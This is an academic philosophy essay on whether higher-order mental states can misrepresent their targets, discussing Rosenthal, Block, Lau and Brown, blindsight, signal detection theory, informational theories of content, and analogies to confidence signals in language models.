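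But a crate can also enclose a picture without displaying it. Frames differ from crates in how people use them, so containment alone isn't enough. Coleman in effect agrees, since he gives his frames the function of displaying sensory states to the rest of the mind, although he admits he has no detailed account of this function. Once other parts of the mind use the displayed state, they can also mishandle it. In his own example, a dental patient who expects pain briefly classifies the cold of the needle as pain. Coleman counts this as an error in thought about the experience, not in the display. His position is consistent, but it also means that error becomes possible as soon as something represents the state.

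Picciuto, unlike Coleman, holds that the quoting state represents the quoted one, so his theory is the test case here. On his theory the frame can't misdescribe the swan experience, which is in tension with his claim that a naturalistic system of representation can always malfunction. But the woman's quoting thought also represents her visual state as one that she is in, or more simply as "my state", as well as displaying it. Picciuto suggests that the mind may by default treat any state that reaches the frame as the person's own. That default could in principle be false, so the frame might attribute the experience to the wrong person.

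In *Misrepresentation and Mental appearance* (2018), Rosenthal, the best-known defender of separate higher-order thoughts, replies to Coleman with a dilemma. Suppose the mental quality involved in seeing red also appears in the higher-order state. If it is a second instance, something has to ensure that the two match, and quotation doesn't do that by itself. If it is the same instance, Coleman has to explain how it can belong to both states. Either way, Rosenthal argues, the higher-order state has to represent the quality to make anyone aware of having it.

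### An exact copy

Something like Rosenthal's dilemma arises in a language model. Suppose the answer state at layer 20 encodes Canberra as the capital of Australia, and layer 30 contains exactly the same pattern. Is the later pattern about the earlier one or about Australia?

It may not be a second pattern, since a pattern that no layer disturbs stays in the running total. In that case, it seems more accurate to say that one state has lasted for ten layers, and that it is no more about itself than a belief held all day is about that morning's belief. Coleman gives a further reason to doubt that a state can simply represent itself. He says our best theories explain representation roughly in terms of causes, and nothing can cause itself.

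Now suppose that attention copies the pattern from one token to a later one, so that the model has two instances of it. A photocopy of a birth certificate is about the birth, not the original certificate. By the same reasoning, a copy of the answer state should be about Australia. But a faulty copy could be judged in two ways, by whether it matches the original state or by whether it is right about Australia.

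| Original pattern | Copy | Copy judged as a claim about Australia | Copy judged as a record of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | right | right |
| Sydney | Sydney | wrong | right |
| Canberra | Sydney | wrong | wrong |
| Sydney | Canberra | right | wrong |

If the original pattern encodes Sydney as Australia's capital and a fault makes the copy encode Canberra, the copy is right about Australia by luck but does not accurately record the original pattern.

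We can't tell which description is correct from the match between the patterns, but we might be able to tell from how the model uses the copy. If later layers use it to choose the next word, it serves as an answer to the question. If they instead compare it with a fresh answer to check whether the model's answer has changed, the copy stands in for the earlier answer, and a copying error would spoil the comparison even if the faulty copy happened to name the right city. The same list of numbers could therefore be a first-order state in one network and a higher-order state in another.

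Even a perfect copy could have been wrong, because the copying might have failed or something might have changed the original afterwards. If the model uses the copy as a record of the original, the condition applies to it as it does to any other record.

### Which state, and whose?

So far the errors have mostly concerned which state someone is in, but a person could also be wrong about whose state it is. A woman who glimpses a tired face in a shop window and thinks "I look tired" may be right that the face looks tired but wrong that it is hers. Shoemaker held that introspection leaves no room for this second kind of mistake. She might mistake anger for hunger, but if she feels hungry in the usual way, she can't sensibly wonder, "Someone is hungry all right, but is it me?" Philosophers call this immunity to error through misidentification.

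One explanation is that introspection doesn't involve identifying anyone. If a person doesn't have to pick herself out from among several candidates, she can't pick out the wrong one. Howell (2006), in *Self-Knowledge and Self-Reference*, tries to reconcile the idea that nothing is more certain than "I am thinking" with Hume's observation that people who look inward find only impressions and no self.

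Some cases challenge this immunity. Some patients report having thoughts that they say belong to someone else. Zakharova, following earlier work, replies that these patients fail to claim a state that is theirs, whereas the immunity concerns claiming a state that belongs to someone else. Gareth Evans raised a harder case, in which an apparent memory derives from another person's past. Evans held that this would only resemble genuine memory. Shoemaker argued that the possibility of such cases shows that the judgment must involve some identification, and so was never immune.

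Zakharova argues that language models' reports about themselves do leave room for this kind of error. Her main example is an experiment in which Comsa and Shanahan asked a model to write a passage and then judge whether its temperature, a setting that controls how random its choice of words is, had been low or high. The model could recognise a low setting but needed further prompting to recognise a high one, and its accuracy varied. Zakharova points out that the model had only the style of the text to go on, and could presumably have judged another model's text in the same way. She compares this to asking someone to write a paragraph about elephants and then work out from the paragraph whether the writer had been anxious. So the question "someone has a high temperature setting, but is it me?" does arise. She proposes further testing whether models judge their own output better than other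 models' output.

The argument is convincing for temperature, because the setting acts on the network's final output and the model has no direct access to it. It is less clear that the argument extends to every self-report, since a confidence signal that depends on activations inside the network uses information that a reader of the text doesn't have. Whose state the signal is about could still be unclear, because a model talking to a hesitant user may represent the user's uncertainty as well as its own. Patching also creates a literal version of Evans's case, since a signal that depends on a patched answer state responds to a state that arose in a different run.

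Even if Zakharova is right, the reports may still be about the models' own states. The woman at the shop window was thinking about herself, although she might have been looking at a stranger. One state can be about another without immunity to misidentification, even if introspection in Shoemaker's sense requires it.

### A narrower condition

Burge's account of why introspection is secure suggests where the condition should apply. Larkin's *Burge on our privileged access to the external world* discusses Burge's claim that introspective judgments are immune to "brute" errors, which are mistakes that don't come from carelessness, malfunction or irrationality. For example, a person with good eyesight who looks carefully at a wax apple may take it for a real one. This is a brute error, and what the object is doesn't depend on how she sees or thinks of it. Burge thinks brute errors are possible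 only where there is this kind of independence.

Larkin objects that Burge's views would allow some ordinary beliefs about the external world to have the same kind of warrant as introspective ones. If so, what matters is whether a state could stay the same while the thing it is about changed or was missing, not whether that thing is inside or outside the mind. A thought of Burge's form can't exist without the thought it contains, and on the quotational accounts a quoting state can't exist without the state it quotes. But a language model's confidence signal could stay the same while its answer state was stronger, weaker or missing.

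One can therefore restrict the condition to states that are about something independent of them, meaning something that could have been absent or different while the state stayed the same. Such a state must belong to a type whose members can be wrong about such things. On this version, self-verifying thoughts and mental quotation are not counterexamples, whether or not they represent anything. The condition still applies to a confidence signal in a language model, so if the signal is about the answer state, signals of its type must be able to get that state wrong.

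## What does a higher-order state represent when its target is different or missing?

Philosophers of consciousness discuss a close counterpart to a confidence signal that stays high after the answer state has changed. David Rosenthal's higher-order thought theory starts from the commonsense observation that we wouldn't call a pain conscious if the person in pain were wholly unaware of it. Rosenthal concludes that a mental state is conscious when its owner is aware of being in it. He explains this awareness as a further thought, separate from the state itself, with a content such as *I am seeing red*. The awareness also has to seem direct, since a man doesn't become consciously jealous just by learning from a friend that he is jealous. The thought itself is usually unconscious, because it would be conscious only if the person had yet another thought about it.

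A higher-order thought is separate from the perception it is about, so it can occur when that perception is different or missing. Weisberg and Rosenthal (2025), in a reference entry on higher-order theories, imagine a woman who thinks *I, myself, am seeing red*. She might be seeing green, so that the thought misdescribes her perception, or she might be in no visual state, so that the thought is targetless. Either way the thought is false, and it can only be false if it still means that she is seeing red.

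Most parties to the debate grant that a higher-order thought can keep its content when it has nothing to describe, but they disagree about what the woman then experiences. On Rosenthal's account, people need actual perceptions of red only to acquire the concept of seeing red. After that, they can use the concept on any occasion, much as someone can think about a letter that nobody ever wrote.

### The objections of Neander and Block

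Karen Neander (1998) asked what a woman experiences when she sees green but thinks that she sees red. If she experiences green, her experience matches the perception, and the thought seems to do nothing. If she experiences red, her experience matches the thought, and the perception seems to do nothing. Either answer seems to conflict with higher-order theory, which needs both states to explain consciousness.

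Rosenthal answers that she has an experience of red. On his theory no perception is conscious by itself, so the thought must determine what the experience is like. He argues that the perception still has a role. It can affect how quickly she responds to the next thing she sees, for example, as perceptions do in experiments where people are unaware of having seen anything. In his view, critics who insist that one state must both guide behaviour and determine experience have already assumed a first-order theory, on which consciousness doesn't depend on awareness of one's own states.

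Block (2011), in *The Higher Order Approach to Consciousness Is Defunct*, applies the objection to the targetless thought and considers this version fatal. According to Rosenthal, the woman experiences just what she would if she were really seeing red, so she ought to be in a conscious state. That state can't be a perception of red, because she has none. It can't be the thought either, because the theory counts a state as conscious only if its owner is aware of being in it, and she isn't aware of having the thought. So the theory implies that she is in a conscious state but leaves no state that could be the conscious one.

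### Replies that keep the thought's content

Rosenthal replies that the missing perception is the conscious state. Lau and Brown explain in *The Emperor's New Phenomenology?* why this is less strange than it sounds. Suppose I believe that you wrote a letter complaining about a new university policy, when you never wrote one. The letter I have in mind is about the policy, even though it doesn't exist. Similarly, calling the missing perception conscious only means that the woman's thought represents her as having it. Weisberg and Rosenthal compare her to Macbeth, who is in some sense aware of a dagger that isn't there.

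Block had accused Josh Weisberg of abusing the notion of what an experience is like. Weisberg (2011) accepted the charge and argued that the higher-order approach explains the sense of that phrase that matters for a theory of consciousness. He also considered a case in which future neuroscientists stimulate only the brain regions responsible for higher-order states, and a person feels pain without any first-order pain. He suggested that the higher-order state may then be the conscious state, in the sense that it is responsible for the person feeling something.

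Richard Brown goes further and holds that having an experience is the same thing as having a suitable higher-order state. This removes Block's puzzle, because the higher-order state exists whether or not its target does. But it means that first-order states are never conscious in the sense that matters to Brown. Weisberg and Rosenthal object that there would then be nothing it is like to be in pain, only something it is like to represent oneself as being in pain. They allow that the disagreement may be about words.

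One can also deny that the woman experiences anything. Jonah Wilberg argued that consciousness is a property of particular mental states, so where there is no state there is no consciousness. Berger, in *Consciousness is Not a Property of States*, replies that consciousness belongs to the person and not to her states, and a person is there in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a defender of higher-order thoughts can avoid accepting targetless experiences by requiring that a first-order perception cause the thought.

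None of these replies changes what the woman's thought means. Wilberg holds that she experiences nothing and Rosenthal that she has a vivid experience of red, but on both views she thinks that she is seeing red. So without settling the dispute over experience, we can say that a state may be about another state that isn't there.

### Making the two states parts of one

Uriah Kriegel and Rocco Gennaro hold that the perception and the awareness of it are parts of a single complex state. According to Kriegel, if either part is missing there is no conscious state, which is meant to rule out cases where the target is missing. Like the quotational accounts in the previous section, this proposal makes the target part of the state that represents it.

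Weisberg and Rosenthal object, asking what would prevent the awareness part from occurring without the perception. If nothing would, the woman could still represent herself as seeing red, even if we didn't call the result a conscious state. Gennaro suggests that the brain might need feedback from the perception to form the higher-order state. That could make targetless thoughts impossible in practice, but only because of how brains work. The higher-order state's content would still not depend on its target.

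Combining a higher-order state and its target into one state doesn't prevent misdescription either. Rosenthal imagines a single state that has the sensory quality of red and also the content *I am having a sensation of green*. The state can be wrong about itself because the quality and the content are different properties, even if one state has both. A defender of the one-state view needs a further reason why they must match. Kidd's (2009) *Phenomenal consciousness with infallible self-representation* offers a theory on which this kind of error is impossible, but only contingently.

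Lau and Brown discuss a view on which the content partly depends on the target. Suppose the higher-order state has a content like *I am vividly perceiving whatever F represents*, where F is a first-order state. The higher-order state then determines how vivid the woman's experience is, and F determines which colour she experiences. If F is missing, she has an experience of seeing some colour, but no particular colour. Lau and Brown suspect that we often see this way in peripheral vision, where we feel that we see colours but can't name them when tested.

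A higher-order state of this kind points to a perception without representing its colour, so it can't get the colour wrong. It can still exaggerate how vivid the perception is, or point to a perception that doesn't exist. When the perception is missing, the state still has some content, but less than it would have had otherwise. So whether a higher-order state keeps all its content without its target depends on whether it describes the target or only points to it.

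### What makes a state the target

Rosenthal thinks the line between misdescribing a state and describing a state that doesn't exist is arbitrary. If a woman who is seeing green thinks she is seeing red, we can say that she is wrong about her green perception, or that she is thinking of a red perception she doesn't have. In a passage quoted in *Is Higher-Order Misrepresentation Empirically Plausible?* (Kirkeby-Hinrup, 2022), Rosenthal adds that the more dramatic the error, the more tempted we are to say that the target is absent.

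There are ways to identify a thought's target other than looking for something that fits its content. Robert Cummins argues in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (1996) that target and content are separate. A representation's content is what it means, and its target is what the system is using it to represent on a particular occasion. An error is a mismatch between the two.

A chess program might store a description of the board with a bishop on c4 when the bishop is actually on b5. The description is wrong if the program uses it as a record of the current position, but not if the program uses it to work out what would happen after a later move. Its content is the same in both cases, but its target is the current position in the first and a possible later position in the second.

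If a hotel register lists Mr Smith in room 12 but Ms Jones is staying there, the entry is wrong about the room's occupant. If the room is empty, the entry describes an occupant who doesn't exist. We can't tell from the name which has happened, but we know from the room number where to look. Similarly, if a person's mind uses higher-order thoughts to track whatever her visual system is currently producing, then her thought's target is her current visual state, however badly the thought describes it. The thought has no target only if there is no such state.

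Weisberg and Rosenthal instead hold that a higher-order thought is never really empty. The word "I" in *I am seeing red* always refers to the thinker, so the thought is at least wrong about her. They add that she will always be in some mental state that could serve as a badly described target. The first point is correct, but it makes the thought false of the person rather than of one of her states. The second is less convincing. Another state doesn't become the thought's target just because the intended one is missing, and a pang of hunger doesn't seem to be a candidate for the target of a thought about seeing.

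A state may also fail to match a perception because it was never about that perception, as with the Canberra signal. The debate about consciousness tends to omit this possibility because the higher-order theorist stipulates what the thought is about. To count any real case as higher-order misrepresentation, we have to rule out that possibility.

### Everyday errors about one's own experience

If people can misrepresent their own perceptions, we might expect to meet some who do. The philosopher Scott Sturgeon used this point against the related theory that we perceive our own experiences through an inner sense. Such a sense should sometimes malfunction, and then someone might look at an object and sincerely judge both "it's red" and "it seems orange". Apparently this never happens. Weisberg and Rosenthal reply that we would find it hard to notice our own errors. If a stick in water looks bent,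 we can feel that it is straight, but we have no second sense to check our awareness of our own states. This explains why the person herself might not notice the error, but not why nobody else has reported a case like the one Sturgeon describes.

Rosenthal thinks higher-order states often misrepresent their targets. Someone who glances at a crowd is typically aware of seeing red and blue shirts but not particular shades, although her visual states presumably represent particular shades. Her awareness is less detailed than her visual states, but it isn't clearly false, since someone who is seeing scarlet is seeing red.

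In dental fear, another of Rosenthal's examples, some patients feel pain during drilling even when an anaesthetic or a missing nerve should make pain impossible. After the dentist explains that they are probably feeling vibration together with fear, they no longer feel pain when the drilling resumes, but they still remember the earlier sensation as painful. Rosenthal concludes that they misrepresented vibration and fear as pain. This conclusion assumes that pain requires a signal from the tooth. If fear can itself produce a first-order state of pain in the brain, the patients were right that they were in pain, though wrong that it came from their teeth.

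Weisberg and Rosenthal find stronger evidence in change blindness, where people fail to notice a large change in something they are looking at. A person may still seem to see the old feature, although tests show that her visual system has registered the new one. Her awareness seems to be of a perception she no longer has. But her visual system could keep representing the old feature while it registers the new one, and then her awareness would be accurate about one first-order state and miss the other.

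### Denial of blindness

Damage to the visual areas on both sides of the brain can blind a person whose eyes still work. A few of these patients insist that they can see, a condition called Anton's syndrome. They bump into furniture and describe people or objects that aren't there, and when someone points out a mistake, they may blame poor light or say they need their glasses.

This looks like a clear case of a targetless thought, since the patient thinks she sees the room and has no visual perception of it, though there are other explanations. She may be mistaking vivid mental images for sight, in which case the first-order state exists and she is wrong about what kind of state it is. Or she may be confabulating, which means filling a gap with a plausible answer without intending to deceive. For example, she might work out from the doctor's voice that there is a man by the bed and assume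 that she sees him, because she has always been able to see before.

If a patient with Anton's syndrome is confabulating when she says "I can see you", her statement is still about seeing, because of what the words mean, and it is still false. The syndrome is therefore good evidence that people can be badly wrong about whether they see, but weaker evidence that an internal state whose function is to monitor vision has gone wrong. Her answer may come from general knowledge and a lifelong assumption that she can see, neither of which is a signal about her current visual state.

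### Visual hallucinations after damage to the visual cortex

People with Charles Bonnet syndrome have vivid visual hallucinations of faces, objects or geometric patterns, usually after losing some of their sight. They are otherwise mentally intact, and can often describe what they see while accepting that it isn't real. Lau and Brown focus on a few patients whose hallucinations followed damage to the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. On one prominent theory, which Block has favoured, conscious vision depends on other visual areas sending activity back to this one. If so, these patients lack the first-order states that conscious vision requires, and a higher-order state may be producing the experience without a target.

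Lau and Brown find it outlandish to reply that the patients only think they are having visual experiences, since the patients are lucid and can answer questions about what they are experiencing. A better reply is that none of the patients had lost the whole visual cortex. The surviving areas could represent faces and objects, and Lau and Brown think it more plausible that first-order states are in these areas than in feedback to the primary visual cortex. The cases are therefore a problem for one theory about where first-order states are, but they don't show that a higher-order state has no target.

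If the surviving areas do represent a face, there may be no higher-order error. The patient would have a first-order state with the content *there is a face*, and she would be right that she has it. Only the first-order state would be wrong, because there is no face. The same hallucination is therefore consistent with either a higher-order state that has no target or a false first-order state, and we can't tell from the patient's description which she has.

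### Blindsight and an estimate that is out of date

In blindsight, people with damage to the primary visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, but do much better than chance when asked to guess where an object is or which way it is moving. Hakwan Lau (2008) proposed that blindsight occurs because the brain has failed to update a higher-order estimate. Ko and Lau (2012) developed the proposal using signal detection theory, a standard mathematical account of how people decide whether a faint stimulus was there.

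On this account, the visual system produces a response of varying strength even when nothing is there. The person reports seeing something when the response exceeds a threshold, called the criterion. If responses to a stimulus follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the criterion is $c$, then

$$P(\text{yes}) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{c - \mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

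where $\Phi(z)$ is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. To set a sensible criterion, the brain has to allow for how strong its responses usually are with and without a stimulus. Lau's idea is that the injury weakens the responses, but the brain keeps a criterion that suited the old ones.

Suppose the average response is 0 when there is no stimulus, and the injury shrinks both the average response to a stimulus and the random variation around it. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

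| Situation | Mean response to a stimulus | Standard deviation | Criterion | Says yes to a stimulus | Says yes to nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the injury | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 93% | 7% |
| After the injury, old criterion | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2% | 0.1% |
| After the injury, new criterion | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 69% | 31% |

With the old criterion, the patient almost never reports seeing the stimulus. But if she has to say which of two moments contained it, she can choose the one with the stronger response and be right about 76% of the time. Her guesses use the responses, which still carry information, while her reports depend on an outdated estimate.

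Lau and Brown describe an experiment by Rahnev and colleagues (2011) that produced the opposite error in healthy people. The researchers showed striped patterns in places participants were attending to and places they weren't, and made the unattended patterns stronger so that both were equally easy to detect. Participants reported seeing a pattern more often in the unattended places, whether or not one was there. When the task was to judge the tilt of the stripes, they rated the unattended patterns as more visible but judged their tilt no more accurately.

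The model explains this by assuming that inattention makes responses more variable and that people use the same criterion for both places. For instance, if attended patterns produce responses with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and unattended patterns produce responses with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, people using a criterion of 1.5 would say yes to 31% of the attended patterns and 60% of the unattended ones. The participants kept this bias even when they got feedback after each trial, which suggests that it wasn't a deliberate strategy.

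Critics dispute whether blindsight patients lack visual experience. Some patients report a vague sense that something happened, and the philosopher Ian Phillips has argued that blindsight is poor conscious vision combined with cautious reporting. If he is right, the criterion explains what patients are willing to say, and they might not be wrong about their own states. Some patients have also lived with their injuries for decades, so their brains have had a long time to correct a wrong estimate.

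Even if Lau is right about the criterion, the criterion may not be about the visual responses. Lau and Brown argue that it is higher-order because setting it requires the brain to represent the average level and variability of its own activity, which are properties of first-order states and not of objects. But a criterion can depend on these properties without anything in the brain representing them. The brain might raise the criterion a little whenever it reports something that turns out not to be there, and lower it whenever it misses something. The criterion would end up in a suitable place, just as someone can find a good oven setting by trial and error without measuring the temperature.

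Lau and Brown add that even if the brain sets the criterion in some other way, the mechanism is probably in the prefrontal cortex, which they have agreed to count as higher-order for the purposes of their argument. That classifies the mechanism by its location rather than by what it represents. If the brain sets the criterion using a separate estimate of how strong its visual responses are, then after the injury that estimate is wrong about those responses. If the brain has only adjusted a threshold by trial and error, the threshold has become unsuitable, but it doesn't misrepresent any state.

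## Why does a reliable correlation not show which thing a signal is about?

Lau's account of blindsight left open whether the brain's criterion is about its visual responses or merely depends on them. In *Can Informational Theories account for Metarepresentation?*, Sebastián and Artiga argue that we can't settle questions of this kind by finding what a state correlates with most closely. They argue that theories on which conditional probabilities alone determine a state's content give us no way to distinguish a higher-order state, which they call a metarepresentation, from a first-order state that another internal state regularly causes.

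### Usher's rule

A theorist who gives up Dretske's requirement of certainty has to say how strong a correlation is strong enough, and any cutoff, such as 0.9, looks arbitrary. The newer theories avoid a cutoff by comparing probabilities with one another. Sebastián and Artiga take their main example from Usher, who published his theory in 2001. On their reading of it, an internal state $R$ represents $S$ if and only if it meets two conditions:

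- Best cause: $P(R \mid S) > P(R \mid S')$ for every rival cause $S'$.
- Best representation: $P(S \mid R) > P(S \mid R')$ for every rival representation $R'$ in the same system.

The woman's horse state sometimes occurs when she sees a cow on a dark night. Under Usher's rule, the state can represent horses if horses are more likely than anything else to trigger it and no other state of hers makes the presence of a horse more probable. Cows trigger it only occasionally, so they aren't part of its content, and she is wrong when a cow triggers it. Many neuroscientists use a similar rule when they take a cell in the early visual system to represent whichever stimulus is most likely to make it respond strongly.

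### A state about a moving red object

When a red object moves towards someone, separate parts of her visual system produce one state that represents red and another that represents motion. Later processing combines these into a state that represents a moving red object. Sebastián and Artiga argue that, under Usher's rule, this combined state can be about the two earlier states rather than the object.

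The object affects the combined state only by way of the earlier states. Mathematicians call such a sequence a Markov chain. If $X$ affects $Z$ only through $Y$, then a theorem called the data processing inequality applies:

$$I(X;Z) \leq I(Y;Z)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a typist works only from a reporter's notes of a speech. The typescript can't carry more information about the speech than it carries about the notes. The typist may garble something in the notes, but she can't restore a remark the reporter left out.

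The theorem is about averages, whereas Usher's rule compares single probabilities, so the argument needs another step. Let $O$ be the presence of a moving red object, $E$ the occurrence of both earlier states, and $C$ the occurrence of the combined state. Since $O$ affects $C$ only through $E$,

$$P(C \mid O) = P(E \mid O)\,P(C \mid E) + P(\text{not } E \mid O)\,P(C \mid \text{not } E)$$

The probability of the combined state given the object is a weighted average of $P(C \mid E)$ and $P(C \mid \text{not } E)$, so it can't exceed the larger of them, $P(C \mid E)$. For example, suppose the object triggers both earlier states 90% of the time, and the combined state occurs 95% of the time when they are present and 1% of the time when they aren't. The probability of the combined state is then 95% given the earlier states but only 85.6% given the object. The two probabilities are equal only if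 the object always triggers the earlier states, and otherwise the earlier states are the better cause.

One objection appeals to perceptual constancy. A tomato looks red in sunlight and indoors, although it reflects far more light to the eye in the sun. Different lighting might therefore produce different early colour states, A, B and C, which all lead to the same combined state, and the object might correlate with the combined state better than any one of them does. Sebastián and Artiga reply that the combined state would then represent the motion state together with *A or B or C*. They may not need this reply, because the best-cause condition depends only on how likely the combined state is once a candidate cause has occurred, and a single early state can make it as likely as the object does.

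The best-representation condition might still rule out the earlier states if some other state were a better sign of them than the combined state is. But a simple visual system might have no other states, and if most red things move and most moving things are red, there may be no better sign. In *Information and Metacognition*, an earlier version of the paper, Sebastián and Artiga consider a world in which most moving things are green. The state for moving green objects is then a better sign of motion than the state for moving red objects, so it counts as being about the motion state instead.

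Some philosophers would add that a state isn't higher-order unless it represents the other state as a representation, not just as a pattern of firing. Adding this requirement doesn't help Usher's rule, which gives each state at most one content. If the rule picks the earlier states as the combined state's content, it wrongly implies that the combined state isn't about the moving red object, whether or not the requirement is met.

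### A thought about seeing red

The rule can also go wrong in the opposite direction, by implying that a higher-order state is about something outside the mind. For example, a first-order state might represent red, and a higher-order state about it might be the thought *I am seeing red*. Sebastián and Artiga suppose that red things cause the first-order state 60% of the time and pink things 15% of the time, so red things are its best cause. The higher-order state occurs only when the first-order state is strong enough to meet a threshold of 0.8. Since 0.8 is more than 0.6, they conclude that the higher-order state makes the presence of a red thing more probable than the first-order state does.

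The figures don't quite work, because if red things cause the first-order state 60% of the time, they can't cause a strong version of it 80% of the time. The argument depends instead on the probability of a red thing given the state. An invented example gives the intended result. Suppose a woman comes across 100 red things, 60 of which trigger the first-order state, and other things trigger it on 40 further occasions. The state is strong enough to produce the thought on 50 of its 100 occurrences, 40 with a red thing present and 10 without. A red thing is then present on 60% of the occasions when the first-order state occurs, but on 80% of the occasions when the thought occurs. The thought is therefore the better representation of red things, so on Usher's rule the first-order state doesn't represent them at all.

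The best-cause condition still gives the right answer about the thought. The thought occurs on 50 of the 100 occasions when the first-order state is present, but on only 40 of the 100 occasions when a red thing is present. The inequality helps here because red things affect the thought only through the first-order state.

Sebastián and Artiga therefore add what they call a deviant path, in which another stimulus that often accompanies red things can trigger the higher-order state directly. For instance, the smell of ripe strawberries might sometimes make the woman think that she is seeing red when the light is too dim for her visual system to register the colour. Suppose the smell is present only on the 40 occasions when a red thing fails to trigger the first-order state, and prompts the thought on 16 of them. The probability of the thought is now 56% given a red thing, 50% given the first-order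 state, and 40% given the smell. Under Usher's rule, *I am seeing red* is therefore about red things.

A defender could accept this result and say that in such surroundings the thought is about red things. But then the woman could not believe that she is seeing red, just because strawberries happen to grow nearby. If higher-order theories of consciousness are right, she also could not consciously experience red. Sebastián and Artiga find this extremely implausible. They don't claim that every higher-order state would be assigned the wrong content, since the example needs special circumstances, but a general theory of content has to be right in those circumstances too.

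Theories based on correlation have a known problem picking out one link in a causal chain. A frog's state might represent a fly, or only the light that reaches the frog's eyes from the fly. These theories usually assign content that is too close to the state in the chain. Here they do so for the combined state, but they assign the thought content that is too far away.

### Cases in which the object and the state come apart

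In the strawberry example, a red thing and the first-order state are present together on 60 occasions. These occasions, and those when neither is present, count equally for both candidate contents. The difference in probability comes only from the 40 occasions when a red thing fails to trigger the state and the 40 when the state occurs without a red thing. If the woman's visual system never made a mistake, red things and the state would always occur together, and no amount of data about when the thought occurs could favour one content over the other.

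The table covers the 66 occasions on which she has the thought.

| Red thing | First-order state | Occasions | Thought judged as about her visual state | Thought judged as about red things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | 40 | right | right |
| absent | present | 10 | right | wrong |
| present | absent | 16 | wrong | right |

The thought is sometimes wrong on either reading, so Usher's rule allows for error. But the rule determines which thoughts are wrong by counting how often each kind of mismatch occurs, and an error shouldn't become correct because the woman makes it more often. If the smell prompted the thought only nine times, the probability would be 49% given a red thing, and those nine thoughts would be errors about her visual state. If it prompted the thought 11 times, the probability would be 51%, and all 11 would be correct thoughts about red things.

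The same problem arises for the signal that accompanies the answer "Canberra". A researcher could find cases in which familiarity, strength and truth don't occur together, or produce them by intervening on the model. These cases would show what the signal tracks, but she would still need another reason to count a particular mismatch as an error.

### Excluding internal causes

The neuroscientist and philosopher Chris Eliasmith anticipated part of this problem. He noted that a neural state probably depends most strongly on another neural state that feeds into it, rather than on anything in the outside world. He therefore proposed that a state represents the causes on which it depends most strongly, provided that they don't "fall under the computational description" of the system. For example, activity in the primary visual cortex depends closely on activity in the thalamus, which passes on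 signals from the eyes. Since the two are steps in one computation, the condition rules out thalamic activity as what the cortical activity represents.

Sebastián and Artiga find Eliasmith's condition ad hoc and doubt that it works. Some philosophers hold that we can't say which computation a system performs without first saying what its states represent. If they are right, the condition presupposes the contents it is meant to determine. Sebastián and Artiga acknowledge that this view of computation is controversial.

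Their other objection, which doesn't depend on that view, is that Eliasmith's condition would make it impossible to have a state about one's own visual state, since the two are presumably part of the same computation. Higher-order theories of consciousness may be false, but a definition of representation shouldn't be enough to refute them. In a language model, the answer state and the confidence signal also belong to one computation, so under Eliasmith's condition the signal couldn't be about the answer state, whatever the experiments showed.

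Sebastián and Artiga raise a similar difficulty for the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who identifies a signal's informational content with a list of how much it changes the probability of each possible state of affairs. Each entry has the form

$$\log_2 \frac{P(S_i \mid R)}{P(S_i)}$$

so a value of 1 means that the signal doubles the probability of $S_i$. If the list leaves out the system's own states, no signal can be about them. If the list includes them, a first-order signal and a higher-order one may both have large values for internal states and for external ones, and nothing in the lists need show which signal is which.

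### Adding functions

Sebastián and Artiga think an appeal to functions is more promising. A higher-order state would have the function of indicating another internal state, and a first-order state would have the function of indicating something else. If the thought *I am seeing red* has the function of indicating the woman's visual state, then it is an error whenever the smell of strawberries prompts it in the dark, however often that happens.

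But we then have to explain why its function is to indicate her visual state and not red things. Sebastián and Artiga suggest that the details of selection, or of the mechanisms that send and receive the signal, might explain this. They also warn that if functions can settle a state's content by themselves, its correlations may no longer matter to the theory.

Another approach starts from the idea, which the philosopher Nicholas Shea relies on in a reply to commentators on his work, that misrepresentation explains failure. Suppose the woman uses her thought to find ripe fruit. If the smell prompts the thought, she may still find a strawberry, even though her visual system hasn't registered the colour. But if she uses the thought to judge whether there is enough light to sort ripe fruit from unripe by eye, the same thought will lead her to sort badly. The thought therefore has a better claim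 to be about her visual state in the second case than in the first. This difference appears only when the fruit's colour and her visual state don't match.

### Reward prediction errors

Shea (2012), in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational*, argues that some fairly simple signals in the brain are higher-order. Many models of learning assume that an animal stores an estimate $V$ of the reward that an action will bring. When the action brings a reward $r$, the system computes the difference between them, called the reward prediction error, and uses it to adjust the estimate:

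$$\delta = r - V, \qquad V_{\text{new}} = V + \alpha\delta$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ determines how far the estimate moves.

Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found a signal of this kind in midbrain neurons that release dopamine. They recorded from monkeys that had learned to expect a squirt of juice about a second after a cue, such as a flash of light. When juice arrived without the cue, the neurons fired more than usual. When the cue came first, they fired more after the cue but didn't respond to the juice. When the cue came without the juice, their firing dropped at the moment the juice was due. If the neurons simply signalled reward, they should have responded to the juice whether or not the monkey expected it.

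For Shea, a state is a metarepresentation if its correctness depends on the content of another representation. Merely concerning another representation isn't enough. A blog post with the same title as the paper, *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2014), illustrates this with a price tag. Someone who remarks that the price is lower than last week is talking about the tag's content, while someone who remarks that the tag came from a dot-matrix printer is not. Shea holds that the prediction error is correct when the stored estimate differs from the reward by the amount the signal indicates, and that it is also an instruction to revise the estimate in proportion.

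On a rival reading, the signal is about the reward. Neuroscientists often describe it that way. *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond*, for example, describes these signals as indicating whether outcomes were better or worse than expected. Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, a paper about animal studies, give a general reason to take this reading seriously, which is that one process can monitor or control another without being about it. The brain has a system that monitors perceptions and memories outside the focus of attention and picks out the relevant ones. According to Carruthers and Williams, this system monitors the content of those states, such as a sudden movement, and not the states themselves. A defender of the rival reading could likewise say that the prediction error compares two amounts of juice.

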